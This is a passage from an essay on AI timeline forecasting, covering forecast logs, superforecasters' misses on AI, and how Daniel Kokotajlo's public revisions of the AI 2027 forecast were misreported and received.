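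Proxies can also give conflicting evidence. In late 2023, Cotra expected a set of new benchmarks for AI agents to last two or three years before AI systems mastered them. About a year later, they looked likely to last half as long. She had also expected to have an AI assistant by then that was good enough to book flights and restaurants for her, but she didn't. The benchmark progress suggested shorter timelines, while the lack of such an assistant suggested longer ones. She wrote that if both the benchmark results and the assistants had arrived, her timelines would have been the same as Kokotajlo's.

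Kokotajlo gave almost no weight to the lack of widely useful assistants, because he expected them to appear only a year or two before superintelligence. His own median stayed at 2027 throughout 2024, even though AI agents had improved faster than he expected and large new models had arrived more slowly. An itemised log would record both surprises, which the unchanged median does not show. A forecaster would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

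The AI researcher Ege Erdil, who took part in the same 2023 discussion, had suggested that a single AI company might earn about $30 billion a year in ten years. Ryan Greenblatt later calculated that, on the existing trend, OpenAI would reach that figure in about three. Erdil agreed that revenue and progress in mathematics had exceeded his expectations, but he moved his median for the automation of all remote work only from 40 years away to 30. He thought that agency and the ability to stay coherent over long tasks mattered more, and that these had improved about as fast as he had predicted. His position is reasonable, but it shows that a forecaster can be badly wrong about a proxy without having to change the main forecast much.

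If Erdil had written in 2023 that $30 billion in revenue by 2026 would take ten years off his median, a reader could now check whether he followed his own rule. Without such a note, a forecaster can easily decide after a miss that the proxy was never very important.

*AI 2027* made it possible to compare predictions with events on a larger scale, because its detailed scenario contains many claims that can be checked long before superintelligence is predicted to arrive. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2030 in November 2025 because of such a comparison. This gives forecasters feedback within months, which is much better than waiting for 2030, but it also gives them many small reasons to move their estimates back and forth.

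### Superforecasters and AI

Superforecasters have better records than almost anyone on geopolitical questions, so their forecasts about AI test whether that skill carries over. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' forecast had a Brier score of 0.95, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 20% would have given the outcome nearly nine times the probability they did.

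One miss is a reason to doubt that practice forecasting elections and wars makes people good at forecasting AI. It doesn't discredit a long record, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen.

Whether the miss also supports Liam Robins's suspicion that superforecasters underestimate the danger depends on why their estimates of it are low. He took from the 2026 survey a 0.88% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. If that figure came from a 25% chance of AGI by then and a 3.5% chance of such a disaster if AGI arrives, even certainty about AGI by 2050 would raise it only to 3.5%. The Olympiad result is evidence about the chance of AGI, but tells us very little about the chance of disaster if it arrives. If the superforecasters had instead put AGI by 2050 at 5%, the same 0.88% would imply a 17.6% chance of disaster given AGI, and correcting their view of AI progress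 could raise the estimate much further. Only a superforecaster who had recorded the two probabilities separately could say which case applies.

### The missing experiment

No study seems to have tested AI belief logs directly, and none of the tournament experiments compared people who kept a log with people who didn't. The evidence so far suggests that an hour of good training helps and that recording predictions without such training has little detectable effect.

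A proper test would randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same training and the same AI questions, all resolving within a year. One group would keep a log with reasons, see its calibration chart and review old entries before making new ones. The other would submit its forecasts and never see them again. At the end, both would forecast a new set of questions, so that memory of the earlier ones didn't affect the comparison of their judgment.

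An experiment to test whether keeping a log improves judgment would have to be large. In the tournament's second year, probability training improved scores by about 0.15 on a scale where individual forecasters varied by a standard deviation of 0.25. If keeping a log improved scores by a third as much, the experiment would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Only a handful of people have published a series of AI timelines, so the volunteers would have to be newcomers, whose results might not apply to someone like Kokotajlo, who has been revising the same forecast for years.

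## The social costs and rewards of revising in public

Daniel Kokotajlo has revised his AGI forecast for years in front of a growing audience. In January 2026, several news outlets misreported his latest revision, saying his predicted date had slipped from 2027 to the 2030s, or in some versions to 2034. His median for AGI had actually moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

### How 2027 became 2034

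The confusion started with the title of *AI 2027*. Lifland said on AXRP that the scenario ran at roughly the pace of Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, that median had moved to 2028. Kokotajlo explained in a comment under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that it was too late to rewrite the whole story for a later year. The scenario's first footnote described 2027 as something like the group's mode, and Astral Codex Ten announced the scenario with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo had considered the title "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but discussions convinced him that the title should be short and have a 27 in it.

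In the months after AI 2027 was published, a forum reader warned that revising the forecast quietly would backfire. The public would not know that the authors' views had changed, and when people noticed, it would look as if the group had altered a prediction to fit the evidence. The reader wanted them to publicize the change early, perhaps by renaming the scenario "If AI was 2027", or at least by repeating a short phrase such as "nearly unchanged: 2028 not 2027". The reader expected some people to gloat that the authors had backed out, but thought ordinary readers would trust them more in the long run.

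Kokotajlo answered that the group was worried about this too. He thought renaming the scenario had large drawbacks as a way to publicize something they had said from the beginning, but added that maybe they needed to "suck it up and do it". They kept the name. He also mentioned plans for a blog post on how their timelines had changed and for a second scenario, "AI 2032", based on Lifland's median.

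In November 2025 Kokotajlo posted that things were going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. He wrote that his and his co-authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) listed the post, along with the reaction "bro what" from an OpenAI employee known as Roon. On 22 November Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to the introduction of *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat longer.

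The new forecasting model came out at the end of December, on a website that displayed a date for each milestone. The Japanese explainer *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?"; 一色, 2026) gives those dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. It warns that they are representative values from a probabilistic model, not fixed dates. They were also almost certainly Lifland's dates, because the site used his median parameters by default.

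Few headlines in early January were so careful. The Guardian ran "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". Inc said the expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described the forecast as a "doom timeline". According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), Kokotajlo and his collaborators were "backpedaling". The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın eski uzmanından itiraf* presented the revision as a confession.

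The AI Futures Project replied later that month and listed three kinds of error:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident that an AI milestone would arrive in 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the authors' old mode with the new model's output at median parameters.
- The same four treated the website's default dates as Kokotajlo's, when they came from Lifland's parameters.

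The second error distorted the numbers most. Suppose someone gives AGI a 12% chance of arriving in 2027, 11% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 9% in 2030 and 8% in 2031, and spreads the other 50% over later years. Their most likely year is 2027 and their median is the end of 2031. A reporter who printed the most likely year in April and the median in January would announce a four-year delay, although the forecast hadn't changed.

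On the dates Lifland plots, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, while the gap between 2027 and 2034 is nearly three times as long. The AI Futures Project accepts part of the blame. It calls the comparison of the mode with the median "wrong, but tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The website stated whose parameters it was using in the top left corner, but the group switched the default to Kokotajlo's after the articles came out. It also admits that people other than journalists had trouble following how its views had changed.

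eWeek had less excuse. It quoted Kokotajlo's November post and then told readers that 2027 had been "only a central estimate" at publication. In the same post he had written that the authors' timelines were already longer than that.

### Wrong, inconsistent or late

Ten months after those headlines, the group returned to a 2027 forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the fastest version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

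They now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching that milestone before 2029. In the update, the forecasters' probabilities that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35 to 65%.

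Anyone who wants to call the group inconsistent now has plenty of material. The writer of *My AI predictions for 2027* had also looked forward to gloating at Christmas 2027 about having been right. One of the scenario's authors replied that they all expected AGI later than 2027 as well, and asked for the critic's own 50% date. The critic had been preparing to refute the year in the scenario's title, which was earlier than the group's own forecasts.

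People who revise in public can also be criticized for doing so too late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of reactions to METR's report, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but says that many people were making up for an earlier failure to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going, and he asks what anyone had expected METR to find. His complaint applies the martingale property, which implies that people should already have made any revision they could have foreseen from public information. The group would presumably reply by citing its own 4%, which shows how unexpected the report was under its model. But one method in the November update extends a graph of automation at Anthropic that the company itself had published, so the group had at least some of the evidence from another source.

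People seem to judge a change of mind more harshly when the original view was defended on moral grounds. In *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017), 5,552 participants across 15 studies judged leaders who had changed position. They rated leaders who had given moral reasons for their first view as more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had given practical reasons. The effect held even among participants who agreed with the new view. A date for AGI is a practical claim, so changing it should draw fairly little criticism. A p(doom) often comes with a moral appeal to pause or regulate AI, and people who heard the number as part of that appeal may see lowering it as a betrayal.

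Admitting a factual error may even help a person's reputation among experts. For *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) gave 281 published scientists hypothetical scenarios about failed replications. The scientists overestimated how much a failed replication would hurt a researcher's reputation, and admitting the error did less harm than refusing to. But they were judging fellow scientists, and a newspaper reader who remembers only "2027" from a forecast may react differently.

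In *The Self-Presentational Consequences of Upholding One's Stance in Spite of the Evidence*, John, Jeong, Gino and colleagues (2019) also found that entrepreneurs in a pitch competition who backed down impressed investors more than those who stood firm. In experiments, people who backed down looked more intelligent but less confident. These results need independent confirmation because an investigation concluded that Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after the investigation, and she denies the misconduct.

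Kokotajlo doesn't seem to have lost his audience over the January headlines. eWeek's own article credits him with a track record, based on a 2021 post in which he anticipated the spread of chatbots. In July, Axios got the first look at his group's next big publication, and in November he was a guest on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Nobody has measured how many readers dismissed him, so the evidence comes only from people who still wanted to hear from him.

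### Old numbers in circulation

After a forecaster revises a forecast, the old one remains in the places that have already copied it. On 12 October, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that in January Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Voss had both years wrong, and Kokotajlo's group had announced shorter timelines in April and again in August. Four weeks after the article appeared, Kokotajlo and his colleagues were forecasting automated AI research in 2027.

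*На земле только и говорят, что об ИИ*, a column about the summer of 2026 in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, mentioned an updated forecast but left out that the 2027 date had moved. According to the column, Kokotajlo had predicted that AI would surpass humans at everything by the end of 2027. So during the same few months, one reader could learn that he expected AGI in 2027 and another that he expected it in 2034, while his median was around 2029.

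People act on these numbers. Twyman, in *The Good News*, describes the dread he felt on first reading *AI 2027*. A few months before July 2026, he noticed that the group had moved its date to after 2030, and he decided that he needn't be so anxious about the next eighteen months. He thought the group had every right to change its forecast but felt it had done so "quietly". The group had in fact published a note, a new model and a long correction, but none of these had caught his attention as much as the title had.

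Twyman then came across AI 2040, the group's new publication, and wrongly concluded that the forecast had moved by thirteen years. The year in the title is a goal. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), AI 2040 proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI labs more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Once the public expects a year in a title to be a prediction, a group has trouble using one for another purpose.

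Corrections also go out of date. The note in *AI 2027* links to the authors' "latest forecasts". The link still pointed to forecasts dated 26 January 2026 after the group had added AI 2040 to the top of the page, although newer forecasts had been out since April. The January correction was better maintained, and opens with a line sending readers to the April update.

### Colleagues and the pull to stay put

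Ajeya Cotra felt social pressure towards shorter timelines in 2022, and the pressure has become more explicit since. Mowshowitz tells his readers that anyone without "an importantly non-zero chance" of superintelligence in 2027 is making a clear mistake. In a forum debate about Cotra's 2020 forecast, one participant said they had very little "epistemic respect" for people who think that AI ruin is only about 10% likely. Someone in that circle whose estimate has fallen from 40% to 10% can expect a post about it to be received badly, even though most people outside the circle would consider 10% alarming.

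The forecaster's own earlier work is another source of pressure. A number in a spreadsheet takes seconds to change, but *AI 2027* was a detailed story that its authors had already scrapped and rewritten. Kokotajlo said it would be too difficult to keep changing it to match their current views, so the best-known statement of his forecast stayed the same after the forecast itself changed.

In June 2025, while discussing titotal's critique, Lifland considered adding a disclaimer that the timelines forecast relied on many intuitive parameter choices as well as measured trends. He hesitated because he feared that readers unused to such forecasts would dismiss it as useless, though he thought it was quite informative. He also suspected that this might be motivated reasoning in favour of the choice he had already made. People rarely notice themselves doing this, and it probably happens much more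 often than anyone reports.

Writing an opinion down can make it harder to drop, even if nobody else sees it. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) had students compare the lengths of lines while other people appeared to give wrong answers. Students who had first written down their own judgment went along with the group much less often. Writing it on a sheet they were going to throw away reduced conformity about as much as signing one for the experimenter. A private log might therefore make its owner almost as reluctant to change an old estimate as a public one would. But the students could see the right answer, so resisting the group made them more accurate, while a forecaster who resists colleagues doesn't know who is right.

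Economists have looked for the same reluctance in professional forecasts. If a forecaster uses all the available information, one revision of a forecast for a fixed event shouldn't help predict the next. Nordhaus's *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987) found that it often did. Upward revisions tended to follow upward ones, as if forecasters were releasing bad news gradually.

Forecasters may avoid large revisions to protect their reputations, since a large jump implies that the previous forecast was far off. *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?* (Ehrbeck and Waldmann 1996) tested this kind of explanation using forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. Ehrbeck and Waldmann reasoned that forecasters who care about their image would imitate the revision patterns of the most able forecasters. Instead, the biases ran in the direction typical of the least accurate forecasters,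 which fits ordinary errors of judgment better than image management.

Kokotajlo's public record has the pattern Nordhaus described. Every change to his AGI median from February 2025 to January 2026 was towards a later date, and every change the group announced from April to November 2026 was towards an earlier one. That could be smoothing, or the news may have kept pointing the same way for months at a time. A median also tends to drift later as years pass without AGI, which could explain a little of the first run and none of the second. About seven changes are too few to tell whether the pattern comes from smoothing.

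### What revisers get back

The clearest reward is better criticism. *AI 2027* offered thousands of dollars in prizes for good alternative scenarios and ran a bounty programme for mistakes. When titotal published a long critique of its timelines model, Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo with a $500 bounty and a list of their mistakes. A graph they had shared on social media didn't represent a typical run of the model. They had also changed the model without announcing it, for which Lifland apologised. They dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth as well.

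Lifland first wrote that the critique wasn't strong enough to move the group's overall median significantly. He later edited the comment to say that the resulting changes plausibly would, and left the original sentence beside the edit. He lengthened his own timeline within weeks. One reader still thought that the authors had tuned the technical details to support their intuitions, and that "least bad" was a poor defence of a forecast. But the exchange gave the group a better model for $500 and let readers see which objections had worked.

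Informed readers also give credit for precision, even to forecasts they reject. In Redwood Research's post on Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, Ryan Greenblatt says the prediction is very unlikely to come true but gives the company some credit for making one at all. He would have given more if the prediction had been more precise and had come with intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

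Revising a forecast promptly can protect a reputation years later. In the forum debate about Cotra's 2020 forecast, a critic argued that funding and citing the work reflected badly on Open Philanthropy, because the analysis was obviously wrong at the time. A defender replied that the report had never claimed high confidence and had helped people move in the right direction, and that Cotra had shortened her timelines considerably in 2022. The critic wasn't persuaded, but the defence would have been much weaker without that revision.

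Praise in these places tends to come with a request for reasons. Under the group's January correction, one reader thanked the authors for the clarity, "especially given the headlines". Another said the authors' disagreements with their past selves would be more interesting than the changed dates. Lifland replied by quoting the reasons beside his entries from December 2024 onwards, which all came after the two changes he can't fully explain.

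### When others copy the number

A published forecast can also influence other people's forecasts. One reader of the titotal exchange gave little weight to the technical model behind *AI 2027* and updated only on the fact that these particular authors had these intuitions. That is a reasonable way to learn from people with a good record, but the reader's next forecast will then partly reflect theirs, and anyone who treats the two as independent will count the authors' intuitions twice.

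Suppose ten people each forecast the date of AGI independently, and each one's error has a standard deviation of four years. Their average would typically be off by about 1.3 years. Suppose instead that an eleventh person, no better than the others, publishes a forecast first, and each of the ten averages it with their own. Their average would then typically be off by about 2.1 years, because they all share part of the eleventh person's error. Their forecasts would also be half as far apart, so the group would look more certain even though its average is less accurate.

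Copying can also be circular. Some respected researchers at AI companies expected automated AI research sooner than the AI Futures Project did, and the group counted this as modest evidence in its April update. That is reasonable up to a point, since it would be a good reason for doubt if nobody at those companies thought it possible by 2029. But those researchers had probably read *AI 2027*, which Transformer joked that seemingly everyone had read, so the forecast may have influenced the opinions the group was now using to check it.

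The revisions of November 2026 had a common cause in METR's report. Mowshowitz describes new forecasts that followed it from the AI Futures Project, from Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and from Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. But METR's researchers would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the true figure is 1.3 and the AI Futures Project's conversion is right, AI accounts for a factor of only about 1.2, well short of 1.7, and everyone who relied on the report would be wrong in the same direction.

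### Cheaper ways to revise

A private log avoids nearly all of these costs, which is part of why Benjamin Congdon keeps his to himself, but its author also misses out on bounties, criticism and credit. It suits someone whose estimate would cause trouble at work, or who mainly wants to remember what they used to think. If a public forecaster goes private after bad press, their old estimate stays in circulation without any public update to correct it.

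Scheduled updates draw less attention to each revision. The AI Futures Project opened its April post by reminding readers that it had promised to update "in both directions", and its plan to update quarterly gave it a reason to publish small changes. The next update, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly reported that timelines had hardly changed. A forecaster without a schedule would probably not have posted such minor news, but a log without such entries contains only the dramatic changes. The schedule did not soften the November update, which the group rushed out under a title announcing that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All".

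Publishing full distributions would have prevented the worst of the January errors, at least among reporters willing to read them. The correction included Kokotajlo's whole distribution for AGI and a table with modes and medians side by side. A commenter there also suggested fixing the meaning of words such as "likely", as intelligence analysts have tried to do. But people who summarise a distribution still want one date. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, puts Kokotajlo's credence in an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, against about 20% for Ege Erdil. A few paragraphs later, Patel writes that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". This appeared seventeen days after the group published its new probabilities.

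A forum reader in 2025 advised choosing the two to five words people should remember, because many will remember nothing else. By that standard "AI 2027" was a poor choice, and "2028 not 2027" would have been a good one for a few months. A phrase that includes a probability, such as "even odds by 2029", would hold up better, since it at least shows that the forecaster might be wrong.

Delayed release is the least used of the four. The forecaster writes an entry now and publishes it in six months or a year, along with proof of when they wrote it. One method is to post a cryptographic hash on the day of writing, a short code that practically no other text would produce, so that readers can later check the entry against it. The delay gives colleagues time to form their own views before seeing the number, and the forecaster can revise several times in private. The drawback is that nobody can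 use or criticise the forecast in the meantime. In November 2026, by contrast, Lifland and his colleagues thought their news was too urgent to wait, so they published a post that they said might contain modelling errors.
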